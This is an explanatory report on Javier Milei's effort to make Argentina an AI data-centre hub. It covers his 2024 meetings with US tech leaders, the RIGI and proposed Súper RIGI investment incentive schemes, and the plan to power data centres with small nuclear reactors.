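# Javier Milei's courting of US technology leaders and the plan to make Argentina an AI hub

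## The 2024 meetings and the first offer to technology companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has been trying since early 2024 to persuade US technology companies to make his country a centre for artificial intelligence. He began by meeting Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Tim Cook of Apple and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta that April and May. His government offered light regulation, empty land in a cold climate and plentiful energy. It hoped mainly to attract data centres, which house the computers that train AI models or run them for users. The industry measures the size of data centres by the electric power they draw, in megawatts.

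Milei is an economist who worked for the bank HSBC in Argentina and for a large private pension fund, taught at universities for more than twenty years and became famous as a television commentator. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University that hosted him in May 2024, described him as a "minarchist", someone who believes the state should only protect people and their property from aggression. He campaigned with a chainsaw to symbolise the cuts he planned to make to public spending.

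The economy was in crisis when Milei took office in December 2023. Prices rose 26% that month, and by the following May annual inflation was near 300% and a recession was deepening, the Buenos Aires Times reported in *Milei pitches Argentina to Silicon Valley after setbacks at home* (2024). Argentina had defaulted on its sovereign debt nine times, most recently in 2020, and owed the International Monetary Fund $42 billion. Currency controls limited companies' access to dollars, so foreign investors could not count on taking profits home. On his 82nd day in office, Milei told Congress in his *Discurso del presidente Javier Milei ante la Asamblea Legislativa* that this was possibly the most critical economic moment in the country's history.

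AI companies needed places to build. A data centre needs a site, a secure electricity supply with backup, cooling, cabling and guards, according to *Imaginarios geopolíticos sobre la inteligencia artificial en las políticas exterior y doméstica* (Blinder, López and Vera, 2025), a study of Milei's first year. Forecasters in 2024 thought that AI might use 0.5% of the world's electricity by 2027, about as much as all of Argentina uses, according to El Cronista's *El uso de la IA en el Estado*. Companies could consider remote sites because a model can be trained far from the people who will use it.

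Demian Reidel connected these two needs. He trained as a physicist at Argentina's Instituto Balseiro, earned a doctorate in economics at Harvard, worked for JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, and served as a vice-president of the central bank under President Mauricio Macri. By May 2024 he headed Milei's council of economic advisers, and he organised the president's meetings in California.

### The meetings

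Milei met Musk first, on 12 April 2024, when Musk showed him around Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. Milei's office announced that the two agreed on "the need to free markets" and on stable rules to attract companies that promote technological development. They also promised to hold an event in Argentina for "the ideas of freedom", as the Buenos Aires Times reported in *President Javier Milei meets Elon Musk at Tesla factory in Austin* (2024). Some outlets suggested that they had also discussed AI. Gerardo Werthein, Argentina's incoming ambassador in Washington, talked about lithium, the metal in Tesla's batteries, according to DW's *Argentina's Milei meets Elon Musk at Tesla factory* (2024).

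They met again in May in Los Angeles, where Milei was addressing the Milken Institute's investor conference. This time the official account mentioned AI. *Argentina in Focus* (2024), from the Embassy of Argentina in Washington, listed its "challenges and opportunities" among the topics of a conversation of almost an hour. Musk then recommended on social media that people invest in Argentina. Milei brought Reidel to a third meeting, in New York on 23 September, Primicias reported in *Reunidos por tercera vez*. Musk wrote that his companies were "actively looking" for ways to invest in Argentina, but they had yet to announce any new project, the Buenos Aires Times noted in *Elon Musk says his firms are 'actively' looking to invest*. The one tangible result of the friendship in 2024 was permission from Milei's government for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to sell in Argentina.

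Milei met the other four executives within three days, on a trip to California from 28 to 31 May. He talked with Altman for about an hour on the Tuesday. Milei posted a photograph of them with their thumbs up and a line about "the enormous possibilities of a libertarian Argentina", which the Buenos Aires Times quoted in *Milei meets OpenAI boss, chats with Trudeau before speech at Stanford* (2024). Altman and Alex Blania discussed bringing money to Argentina for Worldcoin, according to The Block's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Argentinian President Javier Milei discuss Worldcoin investment* (2024). Worldcoin is their project to scan people's irises as proof that they are human and to give them cryptocurrency. It was the only specific investment mentioned in reports, and it was unrelated to data centres.

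Milei met Pichai and Cook on Wednesday. He told Pichai about the importance of "a regulatory framework that promotes innovation and investment", according to a press release quoted by LatinNews, and they discussed possible projects in digital infrastructure and technology training. The presidency described the talk with Cook in similar terms, adding the hope of a large community of Argentine software developers. It also reported that Pichai had "expressed his enthusiasm" about AI and repeated Google's commitment to the country's digital transformation. Those remarks were general enough for a chief executive to make to any head of state, and *Can Argentina become an AI hub?*, published by BNamericas that week, noted that nobody had announced a specific deal.

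Milei cancelled a speech at a business forum to meet Zuckerberg at Meta's offices in Menlo Park on Thursday. MercoPress reported in *Milei rounds up Californian tour* (2024) that Milei pointed out that Argentina, unlike Europe, had no rules restricting AI, though at all these meetings he also talked about the harm that misuse of AI could do. His office called the meeting "a milestone". The government expressed enthusiasm about "future opportunities for cooperation" with Meta in a communiqué that La Nación printed in *Reunión en Silicon Valley*. The only activity the two sides discussed in any detail was training Argentine developers in AI and augmented reality.

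Nearly all of this comes from the Argentine side. Fox Business asked the companies for comment for its article *Argentina's President Milei to meet with Apple, Google, Meta CEOs*. Google's Argentine office referred its reporters to the president's schedule, and Apple, Meta and OpenAI did not immediately reply. Reidel told La Nación that there was nothing to announce. In at least one of the conversations, Argentina was the customer. Back in Buenos Aires the following week, Milei told reporters that Google had an AI "module" for reforming the state and that his government would move ahead with it, as El Cronista reported in *Cómo funciona la IA de Google que Milei estudia para el Estado*.

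Argentine presidents had met technology leaders before. Milei's predecessor, Alberto Fernández, met Google's chief executive in 2022, according to the Embassy of Argentina in Washington's *Argentina in Focus* (2022), and Cristina Kirchner met Zuckerberg in 2015. But Milei had four such meetings in three days, with an audience that liked his ideas. His schedule for Wednesday evening also included a session with some thirty AI entrepreneurs and investors. In such sessions that week he met, among others, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; John Giannandrea, who ran AI at Apple; Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI; and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" argues for beliefs much like Milei's.

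Milei explained that creed at Stanford on the Wednesday morning, in a lecture of more than an hour on economic theory. He argued that growth comes from increasing returns, meaning that firms produce more per worker as they get larger, as in Adam Smith's pin factory. Large, dominant firms are therefore a normal part of growth. He said regulators try to make these firms behave like small ones because textbooks taught them that many small competitors are ideal. This removes the extra profit a firm earns while it is ahead of its rivals, and so its reason to innovate. His example was Europe, which he said grows least because it regulates so much. He mentioned AI only in passing, but his defense of large firms was well received in Silicon Valley. He told the audience he was developing the argument in a new work with Reidel.

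### The "fourth AI hub"

Reidel pitched Argentina to technology companies in an interview that the Financial Times published on 11 June 2024. He said the country could become "perhaps the world's fourth AI hub" and that investing there would give companies a "hedge" against growing regulation in the United States and Europe. PYMNTS carried the main quotations in *Argentina Woos AI Giants as World Steps Up Regulations*, and the full text is in El Cronista's *Milei quiere convertir a Argentina en un centro mundial de inteligencia artificial*. Reidel said he had been discussing regulation with the companies for months and had come out of the meetings with "fairly concrete" investment plans. He answered those who suspected a publicity exercise by saying that people like these do not meet a president "for a photo op". Neither he nor the companies made any such plan public at the time. Blinder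 and colleagues, who followed the matter to December 2024, found announcements and good intentions but no actual investment.

Reidel's first three hubs were the United States, China and Europe, although in his view "practically nothing" was happening in AI in Europe. His ranking does not match Stanford's 2024 index of national AI strength, which covered 36 countries and placed Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates next after the United States and China. Brazil came 33rd and Mexico 34th, and Argentina was not on the list. A Latin American index for the same year ranked Argentina fourth in the region, behind Chile, Brazil and Uruguay, with low scores for infrastructure and trained people. "Fourth hub" is better read as an ambition to host other companies' machines. A country's research output matters much less for that purpose, which may be why the government could court AI companies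 while cutting its science budget by about a third in real terms in 2024.

Hosting also brings less lasting local benefit than other parts of the AI business. Blinder and colleagues cite the view that data centres are the last link in AI's value chain, since they use a lot of energy, water and construction labour but employ few skilled people once they are running. In *Could Argentina become the world's next AI hub?*, Michael Mandel, chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute in Washington, told the Buenos Aires Herald that models such as GPT are too expensive for all but the largest companies to build, but that applications using those models suit an economy like Argentina's. These applications can run from a data centre anywhere, so they don't need cheap Argentine power or Patagonian land.

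### Whether missing rules attract investment

A hedge is something one buys because it will pay off if things go wrong elsewhere. For Argentina to be a hedge against regulation, four things have to be true:

1. AI rules in Europe and the United States are likely to tighten.
2. A company can escape those rules by locating in Argentina.
3. Argentina will stay free of such rules for as long as the investment needs to pay for itself.
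4. The protection is worth more than the economic and political risk of being in Argentina.

Reidel's argument that regulation was tightening was reasonable for Europe but weaker for the United States. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which places stricter obligations on riskier applications. Reidel called such rules "extremely restrictive" and said they had finished off AI in Europe. He also thought the United States "could end up following the same path", because California's legislators were then debating a safety bill. The governor vetoed the best known of the California bills that September, and the state passed a narrower transparency law a year later. Nick Srnicek, a Canadian academic who studies the digital economy, told the Buenos Aires Herald in early 2025 that American and Chinese law was already "not significantly different" from the deregulated space Milei was promising.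 If he is right, most of the companies Milei met had little need for a hedge against regulation at home.

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that companies could escape European regulation by relocating. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever it is based, and to providers outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output. A model trained in Patagonia and sold in Paris falls under the same obligations as one trained in Lyon. Unless a company stopped selling in Europe altogether, moving to Argentina would help it only with rules that apply where the work is done, such as building permits, labour law or a hypothetical limit on training runs. Reidel expected companies to start moving their people out of Europe and promised to welcome them with "good steaks and Malbec". Srnicek found it hard to imagine top engineers leaving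 San Francisco salaries for Argentina.

It was unclear how long Argentina's lack of AI rules would last, since no law guaranteed it in June 2024. Milei would have needed legislators' votes for the "innovation-friendly" AI rules he had in mind, but he controlled about a tenth of the Senate and had not got a single law through Congress in his first six months as president. Argentina also already had a personal data law, official AI recommendations from 2023 and a programme on transparency in the use of AI, and it had signed up to UNESCO's principles on AI ethics, so it was not quite the blank page he described to Zuckerberg.

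El Cronista counted 19 bills on regulating AI before the lower house in 2024. They did not seem close to passing, since only two deputies besides the organisers attended a discussion of the subject that legislators had arranged. "No stupid regulation is going to pass," Reidel promised in an interview with the streaming channel Club de Inversores. He may well have been right about that Congress, but an adviser cannot bind the next one, and a data centre has to earn its money back over many years, under governments not yet elected. If the state broke a promise not to regulate, a company could not go to court over it, as it could over a broken law. Two years later, the Buenos Aires Times reported in *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* that Milei was still promising "unregulated" AI, by then together with a special legal framework.

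Even some people who wanted Argentina to attract AI companies doubted that a lack of regulation would help much. Agustín Schachmann, a vice-president of sales at the software company Oracle, which was then exploring a $100 million data centre in the country, told the Buenos Aires Herald he was "not so sure" it was an advantage. He said the places that had chosen to regulate AI were those that had adopted it most. This counts against the idea that rules drive the technology away, but it doesn't prove that rules help, since rich countries tend both to regulate more and to adopt earlier. In BNamericas, Andrés Piazza of IDD LAC, a Latin American think tank on digital development, saw an opportunity in Argentina's lack of regulation, but also thought the country should fill the gaps in its rules on data, privacy and security to become more competitive. He pointed out that Chile already had a national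 cybersecurity strategy and a bill that graded AI by risk.

The analysts who advise investors hardly discussed AI rules. Ignacio Labaqui of the consultancy Medley Global Advisors told the Financial Times that companies would need to see Argentina lift its capital controls and pass long-term reforms "before putting in the money". Nicolas Saldias of the Economist Intelligence Unit thought US technology companies were unlikely to invest unless Congress passed Milei's reform bills, according to the NBC Los Angeles report *Argentina's 'anarcho capitalist' Milei meets with Sam Altman, Tim Cook*. In the same report, Mariano Machado of the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft expected the companies' response to be "duly noted".

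Their caution makes sense given what Milei was asking for. The owner of a data centre pays for the building, the power connection and the chips up front, mostly in dollars, and cannot move the building or the power connection if the currency collapses or the next government changes the terms. A small engineering office would be a cheap hedge, easy to open and close. A data centre is much harder to abandon, and the bigger it is, the more its owner has to worry about Argentina's history rather than California's legislature. The government was preparing a remedy. On 12 June 2024, the day after Reidel's interview appeared, the Senate was due to vote on a bill that included incentives and long-term guarantees for large investors.

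## Tax and legal guarantees for large investors

Congress finished passing that bill on 27 June 2024. The resulting Law 27,742, known as the Ley Bases, created the Régimen de Incentivo para Grandes Inversiones, or RIGI. It gives large investors tax, customs and currency benefits and fixes them for 30 years. Technology companies can use it, but mining and energy companies have used it far more. In May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill for a more generous scheme, the Súper RIGI, for projects of at least $1 billion in industries new to Argentina. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026.

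### Which projects qualify

RIGI covers forestry, tourism, infrastructure, mining, technology, steel, energy, and oil and gas. The law, as printed in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial, sets a minimum investment of $200 million, which the president can raise to as much as $900 million for a particular sector. Investors normally have to spend 40% of the minimum in the first two years.

They also have to show that the project will pay back slowly. The present value of the cash it is expected to earn in its first three years can be no more than 30% of the present value of the capital invested over the same period. This rule is meant to reserve the guarantees for investors who cannot recover their money quickly and leave. A mine that takes years to open passes easily, but a data centre that rented out its chips soon after construction might come closer to the limit. Officials can change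 the ratio for all sectors at once.

Each project needs its own company or branch, which may not do other business or own unrelated assets. A technology company with an office in Buenos Aires would keep that office under the ordinary tax rules and put only its data centre under RIGI. Officials have 45 days to decide on an application and can refuse it only for reasons listed in the law.

Decree 749/2024 set out the detailed rules on 23 August 2024, according to the Argentine foreign ministry's summary, *Régimen de Incentivos para Grandes Inversores (RIGI) en la Ley 27.742* (2024). Applications were due to close in July 2026, but Decree 105/2026 moved the deadline to 8 July 2027, Regfollower reported. The same decree opened the scheme to onshore oil and gas projects of at least $600 million.

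The version of the Súper RIGI that the lower house's committees signed in June requires a "new economic activity" instead of listing eligible sectors (Cámara de Diputados, *ORDEN DEL DÍA Nº 149*, 2026). The activity must be an industrial or technological project, or a service linked to strategic digital infrastructure, that could transform the country's production. It must not already exist in Argentina when the law takes effect, except on an experimental or pilot scale. Extensions and conversions of existing plants do not count.

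Ordinary data centres already operate in Argentina, so the owner of a large AI data centre would have to argue that it is a different activity. The bill leaves the measurable criteria to later regulations. The backers of the planned Meitner nuclear reactor also intend to use the scheme. Companies cannot move a project from RIGI to the Súper RIGI, even if they withdraw the first application, so the backers of Stargate Argentina, a proposed Patagonian data centre meant for RIGI, have reason to choose carefully between the two schemes.

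| | RIGI (law) | Súper RIGI (bill, June 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | $200 million, more in some sectors | $1 billion |
| Income tax on the project company | 25% | 15% |
| Tax on dividends | 7%, then 3.5% after seven years | 7%, then 3.5% after four years |
| Share of the minimum to spend in two years | 40%, or as little as 20% by exception | 20% |
| Applications | Until 8 July 2027 | For five years, extendable by one |
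| Stability | 30 years | 30 years |

### Protection against taxes, currency controls and expropriation

Both schemes protect companies against tax rises by freezing the rules. A project company that joins RIGI holds its benefits as an acquired right comparable to property, and no later law may take them away for 30 years. The Súper RIGI bill specifies that neither new taxes nor increases in existing ones apply to the project, whether the increase comes from a higher rate, a wider base or the end of an exemption. The company can refuse to pay any excess the tax office demands, and it still benefits from later tax cuts. The main exception is VAT, whose rate the state can still raise.

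Under RIGI, a company can pay VAT on construction and equipment with tax credit certificates instead of cash. This helps before the project earns anything, because companies normally recover that VAT only once they have sales of their own. The company can also write off equipment over two years and carry losses forward indefinitely. Both schemes waive import duties, which is valuable for an AI data centre because much of its cost is imported hardware. The Súper RIGI waiver covers only goods in the approved plan up to start-up, so under the June wording it would cover a data centre's first chips but not later replacements. The exemption from export duties helps a copper mine more than a company selling computing, because the bill applies it to goods.

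Analysts in 2024 raised currency controls more often than any other obstacle. Argentina has at times required exporters to bring their dollars home and sell them for pesos at the official rate. RIGI exempts investors from this requirement in stages. Under the Súper RIGI, a company could keep 20% of its export dollars one year after its first export, 40% after two years and all of them after three. It could hold foreign loans abroad from the start, and buy dollars to pay dividends to foreign shareholders provided the original investment had come in through the official market. The guarantee does not cover the exchange rate, so a company earning pesos would still lose from a devaluation.

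To address investors' fear of expropriation, the Súper RIGI bill promises that no Argentine authority will confiscate a project's assets. Investors can enforce this promise through international arbitration, which RIGI also offers. Under the bill, a company in dispute with the state negotiates for 60 days and then chooses between the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the International Chamber of Commerce and ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, without having to go through Argentine courts first. None of the three arbitrators may be Argentine or come from the main shareholder's country.

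A project company that made $100 million of taxable profit in a year would owe about $35 million under Argentina's general rules, where the top rate is 35%, compared with $25 million under RIGI and $15 million under the Súper RIGI. A data centre would have to wait for the saving, because writing off its equipment over two years would leave it little taxable profit at first.

Some multinationals might also lose the bill's income tax benefits. Under an international agreement on a global minimum tax, if a country taxes a large company at less than 15%, other governments can collect the difference. The bill cancels the benefits wherever they would only shift revenue to another government in this way.

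### What RIGI has drawn

By 11 May 2026 the government had approved twelve RIGI projects with total commitments of about $26.7 billion, according to official figures in the opposition's minority report on the bill. The projects were in renewable energy, oil and gas, liquefied natural gas, steel, ports, and the mining of lithium, copper, gold and silver, and none was a data centre. The report gives a count of 16 for June, without an updated list of sectors, and attributes 93% of approved projects to mining and hydrocarbons. Companies had submitted 36 proposals in all, worth about $95 billion.

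Commitments, which are statements of plans, are also much larger than the money that has arrived. The report cites central bank data for 2025 showing $27 billion in declared RIGI commitments but only $762 million in foreign currency entering the financial system. The comparison is a little unfair, since companies build mines over many years and can bring in machinery without passing dollars through an Argentine bank.

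RIGI had been open to technology projects for almost two years by then. No data centre was on the list of twelve, which suggests that tax and legal guarantees are not enough to attract one, at least at the level RIGI offers. The government has responded by proposing more generous terms under the Súper RIGI. Its message to Congress, published by the Cámara de Diputados, describes the new regime as an "unequivocal institutional signal" to investors, with stability and legal certainty for large strategic projects.

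### The dispute over cost

The government says RIGI costs the treasury nothing. It told Congress that the tax breaks cannot upset the fiscal balance because its budget includes no revenue from RIGI projects. This argument holds only if none of the investment would have come without the tax breaks.

The opposition deputies who signed the minority report reject that assumption. They cite an estimate by the Centro de Economía Política Argentina, a think tank, that the twelve approved projects will cost $1.8 billion a year in forgone revenue. That is more than the $1.6 billion that Congress's budget office estimated for a law to fund public universities in 2025. The deputies say that oil companies would have invested in the Vaca Muerta shale field without extra benefits. They also cite OECD guidance, which warns that income tax cuts mostly reward projects that are already profitable and are especially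 harmful in natural resources, where the investor would probably have come anyway.

Whether RIGI raises or loses revenue depends on how much of the investment would have come anyway, and the rates in the example above give a rough break-even point. The state gains 25% of profits on projects that came because of RIGI and loses 10 percentage points of tax on profits from those that would have come regardless. On income tax alone, RIGI brings in more than the general regime as long as less than about 71% of the investment (25 divided by 35) would have come without it. For the Súper RIGI, the limit is about 43%. The customs and VAT relief would lower both limits.

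The opposition's argument is strong for most of the projects approved under RIGI, because a mining company has to go where the copper is. It is weaker for data centres, whose owners can choose among many countries, and few were choosing Argentina. A tax break for a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Brazil or Texas costs the treasury little, apart from any public spending on roads and power lines to serve it.

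The think tank also calculated that the Súper RIGI's lower rate would raise the annual cost to almost $2.4 billion. It appears to have applied the 15% rate to projects already in RIGI, which the bill bars from switching to the new scheme. The figure is a measure of how much more generous the new rate is, not a forecast of the new scheme's cost.

RIGI's effect on jobs is also disputed. The economy ministry expects the 16 approved projects to create 52,495 direct and indirect jobs. The minority report compares this with the almost 340,000 registered jobs that Argentina lost between November 2023 and March 2026. RIGI did not cause those losses, but the comparison suggests how little a few capital-heavy projects can do for employment.

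### Whether a 30-year promise can hold

The guarantee lasts thirty years, more than seven presidential terms. The minority report argues that Congress has no power to bind its successors for so long, and that the Supreme Court has repeatedly held that one legislature cannot stop another from changing the law. But the guarantee would not stop a later Congress from repealing either scheme for new projects. Projects already admitted would keep their benefits, and if the state took those away, it would breach the guarantee and face an arbitration claim.

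The promise therefore depends less on future politicians' goodwill than on the consequences of breaking it. Those consequences deter a government that cares about its access to foreign capital. They are less reassuring in a country that has defaulted nine times, because the state may be slow to pay an arbitration award, as with its other debts. In November 2026, lenders still wanted about 10.7 percentage points more interest on Argentina's bonds than on US ones, according to market figures that the news site El Destape displayed with Premici (2026), *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI*. This gap measures the risk of lending to the state rather than of investing under RIGI, but in both cases the investor depends on the state keeping its word.

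Critics also fear that the schemes will limit environmental law. Premici writes that for 30 years nobody will be able to change any tax, currency, economic or environmental law in a way that hurts a project's profits. The stability clause in the June text is narrower. It covers taxes, customs, social security and currency rules, and projects still need the usual environmental permits.

A project in the scheme has the right to operate without interruption unless a court orders otherwise. Provinces and towns must join the scheme before projects on their land can benefit, and any measure they then take that obstructs those benefits is void. The state also may not restrict the supply of inputs for a project's exports in order to put domestic users first. If courts treated electricity as such an input, the authorities might be unable to cut off a data centre serving foreign customers to keep supplying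 homes during a shortage. The main safeguard is in the application process, where applicants must submit a technical study showing that the project will not endanger local energy or water supplies, and officials can refuse one that would do substantial harm to the area.

### The Súper RIGI in Congress

The government did not initially say whom the bill was for. At the first committee hearing, on 3 June 2026, Daniel González, the official in charge of energy and mining, repeatedly told deputies that he did not know which projects would apply. The next day, the Financial Times published an article by Milei inviting AI companies to Argentina, and his economy minister, Luis Caputo, wrote that the Súper RIGI could put the country at the forefront of the industry. The committees signed the bill on 17 June, and the full lower house had approved it by 25 June, according to Bertolotti's *Diputados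 aprobó el Súper RIGI*.

The Súper RIGI bill then stalled in the Senate. The government wanted committee approval on 2 September and a full Senate vote on 10 September. But *El Súper RIGI vuelve a trabarse en el Senado* (Sieira, 2026) reported that senators from allied parties withheld their signatures and asked for more changes to protect national industry.

Their demands stemmed from an old complaint about RIGI. Under the 2024 law, each project is supposed to spend at least 20% of its supplier budget on local firms, but only if those firms can match the market on price and quality. When the detailed rules came out, manufacturers protested that companies had little incentive to comply and would face no penalty if they did not, El Cronista reported. The version of the Súper RIGI that the Senate committees approved also has a 20% local supplier programme "subject to market conditions". Premici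 counts this among the Senate's changes, although the deputies' committees had included nearly the same clause in June. The condition gives AI companies considerable freedom to buy abroad, since no Argentine firm makes the chips used in data centres.

The government's other concession was to require large data centres to have their own substations, according to M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026). A substation connects a site to high-voltage lines and lowers the voltage. Requiring one protects the neighbours' local network from overload but adds no power to the grid. Two days earlier, Perfil's *Súper RIGI* (2026) had described the talks as being about power generation for large data centres, which would be a much more expensive condition.

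The Senate committees approved the amended bill on 20 November. The signers included senators from allied parties and one elected for the Peronist coalition in Catamarca, a mining province. Milei then put the bill on the agenda for extraordinary sessions of Congress, which run from 1 to 31 December, according to Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*.

The bill was still before the Senate on 4 December, according to *Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre* (Balza, 2026). If the senators pass it with their changes, it has to return to the lower house for final approval, and the deputies plan to take it up on 17 December.

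## The plan to power AI with small nuclear reactors

Milei planned to meet AI's demand for electricity with nuclear power. In December 2024 he announced the Argentine Nuclear Plan, with Reidel in charge, to build small reactors, develop the country's uranium and power data centres. The plan soon grew to four reactors, but the only concrete proposal so far is for a single reactor, from the private company Meitner Energy. Construction has not begun, and the reactor could not run before the early 2030s on the company's own schedule.

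### The December 2024 announcement

Milei said AI's potential was so immense that "conventional energy will not be enough to supply this new demand", according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina aims to be nuclear pioneer, President Milei says*. He said only nuclear power was efficient, abundant and quick enough to expand. The first stage of the plan was a small reactor at Atucha, an existing nuclear site about 100 km northwest of Buenos Aires, built with Argentine technology and funded by an American investor. Reidel wanted it running by 2030. In the second stage, Argentina would develop its uranium reserves to supply its own reactors and export fuel.

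Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), stood beside Milei at the announcement. His agency signed a memorandum with Argentina on using small reactors "to meet the energy demands of data centres and AI applications". This gave the plan some credibility, but the IAEA does not fund or license power reactors. The government still needed an investor and approval from Argentina's regulator.

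The data centres were planned for Patagonia. Milei said its "inhospitable lands at low temperatures" were an advantage for AI servers, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei presents nuclear plan for Argentina but leaves out key detail*. Servers in a cold place need less electricity for cooling. In May 2025 the news site Rest of World reported on a proposed "Nuclear City" in the region. At a summit meant to attract US companies, Reidel said the region's problem was that it "is populated by the Argentinians", according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Head of Argentina's nuclear power plant company resigns amid corruption allegations*.

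Atucha already has reactors, trained operators and a grid connection, which makes it a sensible place for a first unit. But it is hundreds of kilometres from even the northern edge of Patagonia, so a reactor there would do little for the remote sites that the government was advertising. It would feed the national grid, and a Patagonian data centre could benefit only if the power lines in between had spare capacity.

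Milei's claim about conventional energy is also doubtful. Argentina generated 153 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, of which gas supplied 49%, hydropower 25%, wind 11% and nuclear 7%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Argentina* (2026). A 500 MW data centre running at full power all year would use about 4.4 TWh, just under 3% of that total. Gas plants can cover gaps of this size. *El sector nuclear sólo operará con una de las tres centrales* (Bellato, 2026) reported that two of the three nuclear plants were out of service in October 2026, one for a long refurbishment and one for maintenance, and that industry sources expected gas to replace most of the missing 1,000 MW.

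Nuclear plants run day and night without burning gas, but Argentina has been slow to build them. Work on Atucha 2 began in 1981, and the plant joined the grid in 2014.

Progress on uranium has been slow too. Argentina stopped mining it in 1997 and imports what its reactors need. Reidel called this "crazy" for a country with its own reserves, according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina aiming for SMR and uranium developments*. He suggested selling reactors abroad only to buyers who also take Argentine uranium. The state oil company YPF created a subsidiary in July 2025 to mine uranium in Chubut, a Patagonian province that bans open-pit mining. The best-known old mine, in Mendoza, needs a clean-up before it can reopen. In May 2026 the government still described restarting mining as a priority.

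### The ACR-300 and the unfinished CAREM

A small modular reactor, or SMR, produces about 300 MW or less and consists largely of factory-made modules, according to a World Nuclear Association definition in a document from the North Dakota Legislature (2023). A large reactor spreads the cost of its building, safety systems and staff over more electricity. SMRs have to make up for this through repetition, as factories produce the same parts many times and crews learn to assemble them quickly. Those savings come with later units, while the first bears the cost of finishing the design, licensing it and setting up suppliers.

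The government has chosen the 300 MW ACR-300 (Advanced Compact Reactor), a design from the Argentine state company Invap. It is a pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the world. Water under high pressure carries heat from the core to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives a turbine. Such reactors need enriched uranium, but Argentina's existing plants run on natural or very slightly enriched fuel, so the nuclear authorities also aimed in 2025 to restart enrichment.

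Invap patented the ACR-300 in the United States in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Argentina unveils private SMR plan*. A patent describes an invention, but builders and regulators need thousands of detailed drawings and calculations. Adriana Serquis, a former head of Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA), said the design "has no engineering detail of any kind". In October 2026 the World Nuclear Association's *Argentina* still described the project as being at an early stage, with licensing and the final investment decision yet to come. Invap has nuclear expertise and has sold research reactors to countries including Australia and the Netherlands, but those reactors make neutrons for science and medicine, which is a different business from selling electricity.

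When Milei announced his plan, he did not mention that Argentina already had a half-built SMR, CAREM, on the Atucha site. The CNEA and Invap had been developing it since 1984. CAREM is a 29 MW prototype whose whole cooling circuit sits inside an 11-metre pressure vessel, where the water circulates by convection, without pumps.

Workers poured the first concrete for CAREM in February 2014. The main contractor stopped work in 2019, citing late payments, design changes and late technical documents, and a new contract followed two years later. Milei's government then cut the funding, and construction stopped again in September 2024 amid layoffs. World Nuclear News describes CAREM as about two thirds complete, while the Buenos Aires Herald puts it at 85%. *Technical Overview of Recent Developments in Small Modular Reactors* (2025) noted that the IAEA still listed it in early 2025 among the few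 SMRs under construction worldwide.

Nobody at the announcement mentioned CAREM or explained why the government had passed it over. The most likely reasons are size and money. The ACR-300 would produce ten times as much power, enough to interest data centre operators, and a foreign investor was willing to pay for it. CAREM depended on a public budget that Milei was cutting, and a commercial version would have needed a new, larger design.

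CAREM's defenders think the government abandoned the more valuable project. In a hostile opinion piece, *No se construirá Atucha III con China*, Arias (2026) argues that CAREM would be in testing by now if work had continued at its 2023 pace. That seems optimistic, because in 2022 the CNEA scheduled the first chain reaction for the end of 2027. Even so, finishing a small prototype would have given Argentina's engineers and regulator practice before they attempted a reactor ten times its size.

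### Ownership and the four-reactor plan

The Ansari Group, a US investment group led by the Iranian-American businessman Hamid Ansari, owns 60% of Meitner Energy. Invap owns the other 40% through its US subsidiary, Black River Technology. Accounts differ on who owns the reactor design. The World Nuclear Association reports that the Ansari Group acquired the patent. Nuclear Engineering International says Meitner holds the licence to deploy the reactor commercially, and the economy minister, Luis Caputo, calls it "an Argentine patent".

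Ownership of the patent matters for Reidel's export plans. "We will license this technology to the rest of the world," he said at the CNEA's 75th anniversary event in 2025, predicting that this would change what Argentina sells abroad. If the Ansari Group owns the patent, licence fees would go first to American investors, and Argentina's share would depend on Invap's minority stake and whatever work Argentine suppliers won. Arias points out that CAREM's intellectual property is wholly Argentine.

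By then Reidel was promising four ACR-300s at Atucha, with a combined 1,200 MW, all operating within five years. He said they would "nearly double" the country's nuclear capacity. Argentina's three plants have a gross capacity of 1,754 MW, so the four reactors would raise it by about 68%. Six months earlier, he had hoped for a single reactor by 2030.

### Reidel's departure

Reidel took over Nucleoeléctrica (NA-SA), the state company that runs Argentina's three nuclear plants, in April 2025. Later that year he resigned as Milei's chief adviser, saying he wanted to concentrate on the nuclear plan. In September the government authorised the sale of 44% of NA-SA to private investors, but the sale was on hold a year later, according to U-238's *Privatización de Nucleoeléctrica* (2026).

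Reidel resigned on 9 February 2026. A week earlier, two managers he had appointed had left after an internal complaint about overpriced contracts. The complaint alleged that NA-SA had paid 1,000% more than it had budgeted for a software service and 140% above market prices for cleaning. These are claims in a company complaint, not court findings. Argentine media also reported that Reidel had run up personal debts worth about $605,000 and repaid them all within 18 days. He disputed the accusations and posted documents on social media, which the Buenos Aires Herald described as heavily redacted. *Demian Reidel les dejó un mensaje a los que lo critican* (Chacon, 2026) reported that in June Reidel publicly asked whether his critics were going to apologise.

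Reidel had been losing influence before the scandal. In December 2025 the government created a Secretariat of Nuclear Affairs under Federico Ramos Nápoli. He is close to a presidential adviser who is at odds with Karina Milei, the president's sister and Reidel's main ally. After Reidel resigned, Ramos Nápoli gave NA-SA's new board three tasks, which did not include the AI reactors: safe operation, bringing in private capital and finishing the refurbishment of Atucha 1.

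### Meitner's proposal and the Chinese reactor

The ACR-300 project continued after Reidel left. In July 2026 Meitner's executives presented Caputo with a proposal to build one unit at Atucha for $1.2 billion, funded entirely with private capital. Construction would take about five years once the regulator had granted the licences. NA-SA would have the right to operate and maintain the reactor. Meitner intends to apply for the Súper RIGI.

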